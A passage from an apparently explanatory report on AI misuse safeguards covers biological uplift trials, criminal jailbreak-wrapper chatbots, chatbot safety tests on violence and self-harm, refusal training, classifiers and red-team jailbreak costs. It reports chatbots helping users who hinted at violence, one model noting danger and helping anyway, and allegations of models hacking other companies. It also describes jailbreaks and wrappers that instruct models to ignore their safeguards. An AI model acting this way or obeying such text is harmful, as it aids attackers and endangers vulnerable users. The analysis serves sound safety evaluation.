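In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also contributed to Zhang and colleagues' trial and to the reanalysis of Active Site's trial. Much of the recent evidence for the more worried view therefore comes from one group, though other researchers can check their data and arguments.

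Active Site's results support part of what Jia and colleagues say. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the people without AI models managed it. Five people completed all the core tasks using only the internet. The need for practical skill is evidently a barrier that some beginners can overcome in eight weeks, with or without AI.

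Sceptics can reply that the trial was much easier than a real attack would be. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Over 90% of them still failed to complete the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain everything without attracting attention and then turn a virus into a weapon, which the trial didn't test. The AI Security Institute considers the risk serious, but says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher can give.

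The sceptics' other main argument is that the information is already public. The virology task in which everyone received the same paper offers some support for this, but the rest of Zhang and colleagues' trial counts against it. Novices without models could search the internet for hours and still got about 95% of the answers wrong. Public information may not be much use to a beginner if it is hard to find, understand or apply. Scientists still disagree, and *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), from MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few of them consider existing measures sufficient.

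Present evidence supports the sceptics' view that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into competent virologists. This is less reassuring now than when Active Site ran its trial, because some of the failures came from mistakes that newer models no longer make. The effect of that improvement will remain uncertain until someone repeats the trial with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

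The argument about practical skill also applies mainly to beginners. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases were already trained, and some evidently had access to specialised laboratories. They have less to learn from a model, but they can recognise its mistakes and act on its good advice, so even a modest saving of time could matter more. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapon. Anthropic said the second conclusion was much less clear than for earlier models.

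## Casual users and determined adversaries

A casual user asks for harmful help directly or makes a few attempts, without special skill or lasting effort. A determined adversary is a person or group that keeps trying, adapts, and spends time or money to get the help. Trials in biology compare beginners with and without a model, and investigators of cyberattacks ask how skilled the attackers were. People designing safeguards also need to know how hard users try, because a beginner who keeps trying for a month may get further than an expert who asks once and accepts a refusal.

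### How they differ

The table compares casual users and determined adversaries on five points. The middle column covers people who rely on others' work, either by copying a published jailbreak or by paying for a criminal service.

| | Casual user | In between | Determined adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | None beyond typing a question | Enough to follow instructions or find a seller | Often high, though a group can hire or train people |
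| Persistence | One attempt or a few | Until the jailbreak or service stops working | Weeks or months, with changes after each failure |
| Money | None, or an ordinary subscription | Up to about $200 a month for the services of 2023 | Enough for staff, equipment and resold access |
| Accounts | Usually one | One, or the seller's | Many, with replacements for banned ones |
| Other tools | A search engine | A ready-made service | Several companies' models, open-weight models and specialist software |

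Skill and persistence often go together, but not always. The scam workers in Poipet needed little technical skill, yet the network they worked for was a determined adversary. A virologist who asks one alarming question and accepts the refusal is skilled but not persistent. Models also make it easier for people to use skills they lack. Among the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, the least skilled users tried nearly as many attack techniques as the most skilled.

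Persistence mainly helps people get an answer, while skill helps them spot errors in the answer and use it. Few casual users would be as persistent as the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application, who found ways to continue after Anthropic's ban.

People in the middle column may have little skill or patience. Using even the most effective jailbreak in Wei and colleagues' study would have taken no more skill than copying text. But someone who has only copied a jailbreak can't repair it when the company blocks it. They have to wait for another, while the person who wrote it can start changing it the same day.

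### What buyers of criminal chatbots received

The first advertisement that researchers later found for a "dark LLM" of the kind Europol had warned about appeared on 12 April 2023, about two weeks after the warning. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) searched 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, from November 2022 to October 2023. It found 25 advertisements for 14 services, which offered help with malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Some sellers charged a single fee and others a subscription of up to $199 a month.

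The researchers then tried to obtain the services, with approval from their university's ethics board. They got nine of the 14, two as free samples and seven by paying. Three other sellers took their money and delivered nothing, including the seller of WormGPT, the most notorious of the services. Other customers complained of the same thing on forums. A fourth seller grew suspicious of the researchers' questions and refused to deal with them.

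The nine services that did appear all seem to have relied on other developers' models. Three consisted of jailbreaks for a commercial chatbot. The researchers traced four of the nine to OpenAI models, and another apparently used an open-weight model without safeguards. Two were good at producing malicious programs that ran and that security scanners missed, but most of the nine were poor at building fake websites.

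WormGPT's seller received at least $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Those payments came from at most 84 customers, unless some shared a purchase, while millions of people were using ordinary chatbots. Some customers got nothing, so the revenue is better evidence of demand than of harm.

Malicious chatbots were also available for free. Lin and colleagues found 198 of them on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can share a customised chatbot. Of these, 184 produced working malicious code in at least one of three tries. Those on FlowGPT had been used about 10,600 times each on average, compared with about 3,800 times for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. Many people may have used them out of curiosity, but the figures suggest that far more people tried the free versions than bought a criminal service.

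Buyers also depended on decisions by companies they had never dealt with. By March 2024 only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped after OpenAI retired the models they ran on, and two had lost the websites that hosted them.

Later services followed much the same pattern. CyberScoop reports that they are usually assembled from open-source models and other tools, but that researchers at the security company Cato Networks traced one to Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and another to Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* explains that the Grok service was a wrapper, a thin layer of software that passed users' requests to Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards.

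FraudGPT, which first appeared in mid-2023, was still on sale in 2026. According to the security company Rapid7 (2026), services like it have become simple wrappers around jailbroken commercial models, and most buyers use them for fraud rather than to write advanced malware. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* goes further, saying that the barrier to entry has collapsed. Trend Micro sells protection against cybercrime, so it has an interest in making the threat look severe. But the wrappers do lower one barrier, because once a seller finds a working jailbreak, every customer can use it until the company behind the model notices.

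### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose that a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others, like a roll of a hundred-sided die. The chance that a person gets through at least once in n attempts is

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, five attempts, about as many as a casual user might make, give a 4.9% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give 63.4%. Banning the user after ten attempts limits the chance to 9.6%, but a person who can open ten accounts still gets 100 attempts.

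Real attempts aren't independent. A safeguard may fail every time on one kind of request and hold every time on the rest. If one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, someone who sends the same request 100 times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding.

After a refusal, people more often change their request than repeat it. If the chance of success starts at 1% and doubles with each attempt because the user is learning, five attempts give a 28% chance of at least one success, compared with 4.9% if the chance stays at 1%. Learning may not take much ingenuity. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), a report on tests by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that users could easily get past ChatGPT's refusals by adding a simple excuse. In October 2025 an 18-year-old in Prestatyn, Wales, asked DeepSeek's chatbot about weapons before he murdered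 his mother. It refused at first, then answered when he gave a fictional reason for asking.

With account monitoring, a series of refused requests can draw attention to a user who would have escaped notice after one. A 99% success rate against single attempts is a poor guide to how a safeguard will perform against someone who adapts. The number of hours skilled testers need to defeat the safeguard is more informative.

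Getting one answer may not be enough to do harm. If a project needs ten different answers, and the user makes 100 independent attempts at each with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of getting all ten is 0.634¹⁰, or about 1%, even after 1,000 attempts. Some of the answers may also be wrong, and the user still has to carry out the project. These odds are much less reassuring if the user finds a universal jailbreak, because the first success then makes the other nine easy. They don't apply to fraud, where a single good message can go to thousands of people.

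### Plain requests that chatbots answer

Some people get an answer to a harmful request on their first attempt. CCDH and the American broadcaster CNN tested this with ten popular chatbots in December 2025, and CCDH published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026), researchers posed as two 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and ran 18 scenarios that produced 720 responses, 72 for each chatbot.

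The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the researchers planted clues to the user's intentions, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of misogynist forums. The users also asked where to find targets and weapons. A question about the layout of a building is harmless in most conversations, so the chatbots had to connect it with what the user had said earlier.

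Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that, on average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged the user in only 12% of cases. Perplexity helped in every response, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude regularly tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76% of its responses. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

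Not all of these were recognition failures. Microsoft's Copilot wrote that it needed to be careful, then gave detailed advice about rifles. It apparently recognised some danger and helped anyway, like the models that Meguimtsop and Acuna tested on misconduct requests.

OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since improved ChatGPT's ability to detect and refuse requests related to violence. Google said the researchers had used an older model that no longer ran its Gemini chatbot. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem and had contacted police around the world more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks.

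The point about the models' age is fair, because the figures describe chatbots as they were in December 2025. CCDH also campaigns for tighter regulation, and it counted very different kinds of help together. Anyone can find a map of a school or the address of a gun shop with a search engine, and the test had no comparison group, so it didn't measure uplift. The test did show that several leading chatbots would, without a jailbreak, help a user who had strongly hinted at violence.

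### People at risk of self-harm

A person at risk of self-harm who asks for something a chatbot ought to refuse is the one in danger, not an attacker. The same failure to recognise a harmful request can hurt them. Refusing isn't enough, since the chatbot also has to notice the distress and guide the person towards help.

CCDH's 2025 tests were about this group. Researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts, posing as 13-year-olds with problems involving self-harm, eating disorders, or drugs and alcohol. They wrote 20 prompts for each account and later sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, which software developers use to reach a model directly. CCDH judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. CCDH chose the prompts to probe severe harms, so the 53% doesn't measure how often teenagers in general get harmful answers.

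The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the ChatGPT conversations. KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the chatbot typically warned against a risky activity and then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. OpenAI said it was still working on how ChatGPT identifies and responds to sensitive situations.

That October, CCDH compared OpenAI's new GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* reports that 63 of GPT-5's 120 responses were harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's 120. The headline overstates the evidence, because chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of 11 responses in a test of that size. The comparison is better evidence that GPT-5 had not solved the problem. OpenAI objected that CCDH had used the API, which lacks some of the chatbot's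 safeguards, and had missed improvements made early that month.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes those improvements. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and says that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. That figure is based on OpenAI's own standards, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT would have done on CCDH's test.

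In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) compared ChatGPT before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. After the launch, ChatGPT still failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have.

Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, and no parent got an alert. Parents got alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Judging messages together helps detect a harmful request split across several messages, but here it seems to have made the system miss a new user who was already in serious trouble.

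OpenAI disputes the findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain missing alerts, but it would less easily explain missed referrals, which come from the chatbot itself. The institute's parent organisation, Common Sense Media, receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, which makes a bias against OpenAI somewhat less likely.

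### People who consulted a chatbot before violence

Investigators found that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had reportedly used a chatbot for months to work on a manifesto and a plan. He too was persistent but showed no obvious skill.

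These cases show that some attackers consulted chatbots, but not that the chatbots made the attacks possible or more deadly, because the attackers could have found much of the same information elsewhere. The cases are also a biased sample, because police search an attacker's devices after an attack, but nobody learns about a person who asked a chatbot for help, was refused and dropped the idea.

The most revealing case about safeguards is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier, after conversations involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI later said it decided not to because the account didn't show "credible and imminent planning". The attacker opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

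OpenAI had therefore recognised that something was wrong, so better recognition of the first account's messages might have changed little. The failures came afterwards, when the company judged the danger too low to report and the ban didn't keep the attacker out. OpenAI has since promised the Canadian government to get better at catching people who evade bans and identifying the most dangerous users.

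The family of a child who was critically wounded in the shooting has sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave the attacker "information, guidance, and assistance", and that the company knew about long-range planning for an attack and did nothing. OpenAI has disclosed, or news agencies have reported, the ban, the second account and the decision not to call the police. The family would have to prove what ChatGPT told the attacker and that it contributed to the shooting.

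### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

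The states' claims are also allegations. They sued under consumer protection laws, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about how thoroughly it tests ChatGPT. A court could rule that the company misled its customers without finding that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The suits also cover incidents in which OpenAI's models allegedly hacked into other companies, which is a separate problem from users asking for harmful help.

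OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate August, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The states answer that the current version may be no less dangerous. The Youth AI Safety Institute's results give the states' claim some support, subject to the dispute about timing.

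### Which group does more harm

No published count seems to compare the harm done by casual users with the harm done by determined adversaries. Casual users probably receive more harmful answers in total because there are so many of them. ChatGPT alone had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If one in a million of them asked for help with violence in a given week, that would be 1,000 people. If ChatGPT helped at the 61% rate that CCDH measured, 610 of them would get help, compared with ten if it refused 99% of such requests.

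Most of those 610 people would presumably not use the harmful answers to commit a crime. Some would be teenagers testing the chatbot or writers who had explained themselves badly. Determined adversaries have already decided to act, and can use the same technology against many victims, as the dating-app studio and the 2025 espionage group did. Per person, they almost certainly do more harm than casual users.

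Severity is harder to compare. Determined adversaries are the more plausible source of a catastrophe, because a biological weapon takes time, money and other tools that casual users lack. But a young person with a gun and no special skill can kill several people within minutes, and most deaths linked to chatbots so far involve individuals like that or people who harmed themselves. Fraud networks and spies cause a different kind of damage, much of which victims never report or discover.

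The way these cases come to light also distorts the comparison. AI companies choose the most notable operations for their reports, which overrepresents determined adversaries, while lawsuits and police investigations follow deaths and so overrepresent individuals. A casual user who got a chatbot to write one threatening message or false invoice will rarely appear in any of these sources. Even with complete records, researchers would have to estimate how many of the crimes would have happened without a chatbot.

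Refusing more plainly worded harmful requests would greatly reduce the harmful answers casual users get, but would do little to stop determined adversaries. In the example, raising the refusal rate from 39% to 99% prevents 600 of the 610 harmful answers to casual users. An adversary who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 63.4% chance of getting at least one.

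## Refusal training and content filters

A company can train its chatbot to refuse harmful requests, or to answer them only as far as it safely can. It can also run classifiers that check the request, the answer or both.

| Safeguard | What it works from | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request, and especially the intent it suggests | Whether to answer or refuse |
| Safe completion | The content of the answer | How much detail to give |
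| Classifier | The request, the answer or both, and sometimes signals inside the model | Whether to allow the exchange, block it or send it for a closer check |

Neither refusal training nor content filters can establish who the user is or what the user will do with the answer, so a scammer's request for an affectionate message can get past both. They are more useful when the harm is evident in the conversation.

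### Refusal training

Refusal training has become more elaborate since GPT-4. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to reason about written rules before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. The company writes separate rules for each category of risk, such as privacy or illicit activity. To make training examples, researchers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant rules to consult before answering. Another model discards examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the chatbot on the remaining examples with the rules removed, so the chatbot has to learn them instead of looking them up. In a further stage, OpenAI rewards the chatbot for refusing when it should.

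This method still has a weakness, because users can influence how harmful their intent appears by choosing their wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on OpenAI's own model, o3, with two requests for the same technical details about a material used in fireworks. One read like an engineering question, and o3 answered it in full. The other sounded slightly more suspicious, and o3 refused. The details would have been equally useful to a bomber in both cases, but o3 responded to the intent that the wording suggested.

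Refusal training works best against casual users, but its effectiveness varies widely between companies. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested chatbots with requests related to violence, Claude refused more than half the time and Perplexity helped every time. AISI also found that some systems that were generally well protected against biological misuse still answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

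Refusal training alone is weak against determined adversaries. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak attempts generated by the company, including many of the most effective attacks then known. The model blocked only 14%. It would probably have blocked more of the jailbreaks that people copy from forums, because Anthropic had picked strong attacks and designed some of them to get past classifiers. But a determined adversary would also look for strong attacks.

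### Judging the answer instead of the request

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a different kind of safety training with GPT-5, which Yuan and colleagues call safe completion. The model learns to give as much help as it can without giving harmful detail. For example, a biology student might get an explanation of how a process works but no laboratory procedure.

The first stage resembles deliberative alignment, but the model learns three responses instead of two. It answers harmless requests fully. When OpenAI restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance that nobody could act on directly. When even partial help would be unsafe, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

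In the second stage, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The training algorithm then uses

reward = helpfulness × safety.

An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative. If a user asks for something dangerous, a complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with a good alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer this kind of answer.

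The formula could also favour answers that break the rules slightly. Such an answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, for a reward of 0.72, which is higher than the safe overview's. Whether the model learns to give such answers therefore depends on how severely the safety scorer marks down small violations.

OpenAI also changed its written policy on illicit activity. The test used to be whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or closely resembled one that did. It is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, which is close to a test of uplift. For example, the model may describe broadly how car thieves work but may not give detailed instructions. Intent still matters when the user states it. If a user says they plan to hurt people, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

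Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 requests on sensitive subjects from ChatGPT's traffic. Each model answered each request four times, and an automated grader sorted the requests into benign, dual-use and malicious. The researchers compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differed in many other ways too.

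GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. In the experimental pair of models, safe completion also made answers to dual-use requests safer, but it made little difference on malicious ones. Safe completion therefore probably explains some of GPT-5's gain on dual-use requests, while much of the gain on malicious ones may have come from other improvements in GPT-5.

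The experimental model trained on safe completions did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues say the additional failures were probably less severe, which would fit a reward that penalises small violations less than large ones.

They also tested 620 requests related to biological risks. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Because GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, the share of all its answers that could have caused such harm must have been more than 65% lower than o3's. But the two experimental models were about equally safe on these requests, so this test doesn't show that safe completion made unsafe answers about biology less common. It does suggest that the method made them less severe, since the experimental models showed a similar shift towards milder harm.

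OpenAI also had people compare answers to 2,000 requests related to illicit activity, without showing them its policy or telling them which model wrote each answer. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe and 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32% of the time, and the rest were ties. In the experimental pair, the safety gap was smaller (90% against 87%), but the helpfulness gap was almost as large (53% against 30%). The evidence that safe completion reduces over-refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents harm.

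Casual users with an ambiguous request now get less detail than a refusal-trained model might have given them, and users with a legitimate reason for asking are less likely to be refused outright. These changes may not help teenagers who ask about hurting themselves. OpenAI broke down its results by illicit activity, sexual content, hatred and sensitive information, so they don't contradict the Center for Countering Digital Hate's finding that GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs.

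Safe completion should also make a cover story less useful to a determined adversary, because dangerous instructions are dangerous whatever reason the user gives. But the training scores each answer separately, so if an adversary splits a task into several requests, each answer may deserve a high safety score even though the answers are harmful together. Yuan and colleagues took their requests from ordinary traffic, so their results provide little evidence of how well GPT-5 resists someone who spends days looking for a jailbreak.

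### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier can block an exchange even after a jailbreak has made the main model comply. It does not need to converse or follow a user's instructions, so its developer can train it for that job alone.

Anthropic begins with what it calls a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content it allows and disallows. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to generate many artificial requests and answers, both allowed and disallowed, in different languages and styles. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these, along with a set of harmless requests to reduce false alarms. To change what it blocks, the company can rewrite the list and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude.

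The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had separate classifiers for requests and answers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the second version, which judges them together because an answer that looks harmless alone can be clearly harmful when read with the request. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in tests by human attackers, but needed 50% more computing power.

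To save computing power, Anthropic added a less demanding check that runs first. It uses signals that Claude already produces while processing the exchange, much like the harmfulness readings that researchers have taken from open-weight models. The more demanding classifier examines only the exchanges that the first check flags. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the second version, the final system uses one-fortieth of the computing power needed to judge every exchange in full.

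The table compares Anthropic's published results. To count as universal in these tests, a jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to all the forbidden questions, ten for the prototype and eight for the second version.

| System | Outcome | False refusals | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attempts by 183 people | Too many for practical use | Too much for practical use |
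| First version | Success rate of 10,000 automated jailbreak attempts cut from 86% to 4.4% | Up by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% |
| Second version | No universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attempts | 0.05% of harmless requests | About 1% |

Anthropic also ran a public contest in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past its classifiers. No one succeeded in the first five days. Over the next two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack because participants got automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough to count, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have updated a commercial product as soon as it noticed the attacks.

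The lack of a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing doesn't establish that the second version is harder to break. If testers still found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The fall in successful attempts when Anthropic began judging requests and answers together is better evidence. The testers also found only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The improvements in cost and false refusals are much clearer, and they matter for safety too, because a company is more likely to keep running a filter that is cheap and rarely annoys customers.

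A good classifier catches most of the harmful requests from casual users that refusal training misses, but only in the subjects it covers. Anthropic built these classifiers mainly to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wouldn't have stopped someone from getting a fake invoice or advice about rifles.

A determined adversary has to get past both the model's training and the classifier with the same request, which is considerably harder than getting past either alone. The adversary can still split the task up if each exchange is harmless on its own. They can also ask for dual-use research help that the company has chosen to allow, as the scientists working on venoms and toxins did.

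### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It finds 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate requests, which is 9,990. The share of alarms that are correct is

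950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%.

Although the classifier judges 99% of legitimate requests correctly, more than 90% of the people whose requests it flags have done nothing wrong. Catching every harmful request would barely help, because only 1,000 of 10,990 alarms, or 9.1%, would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the classifier flagged just 0.05% of legitimate requests, the rate Anthropic reports for its second version, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and 66% of all alarms would be correct.

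A two-stage system can reach a rate that low without checking every request thoroughly. Suppose a first check that takes little compute flags 98% of harmful requests and 10% of legitimate ones. The company sends the flagged requests to a better classifier, because refusing them all would block too many legitimate ones. If that classifier confirms 97% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 0.5% of the legitimate ones, the system again catches about 950 harmful requests and blocks about 500 legitimate ones. The second classifier takes more compute, but it examines only about a tenth of the traffic.

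Misuse that could cause a catastrophe is presumably much rarer than one request in 1,000. If ten requests in a million are harmful, even the better system produces about 50 false alarms for each correct one. A company may reasonably accept that many false alarms for biological weapons, where missing one request could matter enormously, but they would be harder to justify for phishing emails.

These averages also don't show how unevenly false alarms are spread. A classifier for biological weapons seldom has reason to flag a request about tax or poetry, so most of its mistakes affect biologists, doctors, students and patients. If false alarms were spread evenly, at a rate of 0.05% someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would get one about every 100 days. Because they are concentrated, a filter that most customers never notice can make a chatbot almost useless for others.

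When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Opus 5, a less capable model, instead of refusing it. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (2026) reports that almost all biology questions were initially passed to Opus 5, and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

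In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The improvement mainly benefits people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Fable 5 still passed on requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional researchers in those fields gained much less. They may have to use a weaker model, as the scientist studying bird flu did.

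The September release of Fable 5.1 made the cybersecurity filter less strict. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the filter now blocks 60% fewer legitimate requests by mistake. Part of this drop comes from a rule change that lets users look for flaws in software, though not write code to exploit them, so the classifier has not necessarily become that much better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic has decided that allowing this dual-use work does more good than harm, although it will also help some attackers.

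Over-refusal can also push users to other models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, a strict filter may leave the public less protected than a slightly looser one would. Casual users with harmful requests can switch too, and a determined adversary probably already has accounts with several companies.

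### How long experts need to break the safeguards

Companies' own tests are hard to compare because each company chooses its own attacks and definition of success. The AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from several companies by having its experts pose as attackers and measuring how long they took to find a universal jailbreak.

In results published in December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen sharply for some of them. In one comparison, an expert used a publicly known weakness to make a model answer requests related to biological misuse in 10 minutes. Doing the same with a model released six months later took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

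Once the experts had a jailbreak, though, the newer model was not much safer: the attack on it worked 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the attack on the older model. The added protection came almost entirely from the jailbreak being harder to find. This protects very well against casual users, who won't spend seven hours on the problem and wouldn't know how to begin. It protects much less against a group with a skilled member and a free day, or anyone that group shares the jailbreak with.

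Progress also depended on the subject. For one model, the experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. AISI suggests that companies can block a subject more easily when it has few legitimate uses, and some have built extra classifiers for biology alone. The institute's most encouraging figure is therefore weak evidence of how well safeguards work against fraud or cyberattacks, which are far more common than biological misuse.

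Open-weight models were another weak point. AISI's experts needed about 20 minutes to bypass the safeguards on one of these, compared with five hours for a well-defended commercial model. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off its classifiers and cheaply remove its tendency to refuse, and the developer can't fix that copy. Removing dangerous material before pretraining may help, since the model then can't learn it and reproduce it, but AISI says it is unclear how precisely this can work in practice.

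In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. This makes the seven-hour figure less reassuring, because an adversary with similar software might need less expert time.

That July, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a test of four newer models. The group ran several hundred thousand automated requests against them and estimated how much an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity.

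FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence that another company already uses. This supports AISI's view that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much work companies put into them.

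The estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out some kinds of attack, so its $14,000 estimate for the two stronger models does not cover every way of breaking them. An organised group could afford that amount anyway. The seller of WormGPT took in twice as much in less than two months of 2023.

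Such a group would have little reason to spend the money when $58 would do for another model, unless only the stronger model could do the job. Strong safeguards on the most capable models are therefore still worth having. AISI argues that they can delay a dangerous ability becoming cheap and widely available, giving governments and defenders time to prepare. The delay is temporary, because other developers will eventually build models with the same ability at lower cost.

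Companies can also repair a filter after someone breaks it. In the summer of 2026, a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the United States to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model had returned by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Such a repair stops people who only copied the jailbreak, but its inventor can look for another.

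### Anthropic's release pause

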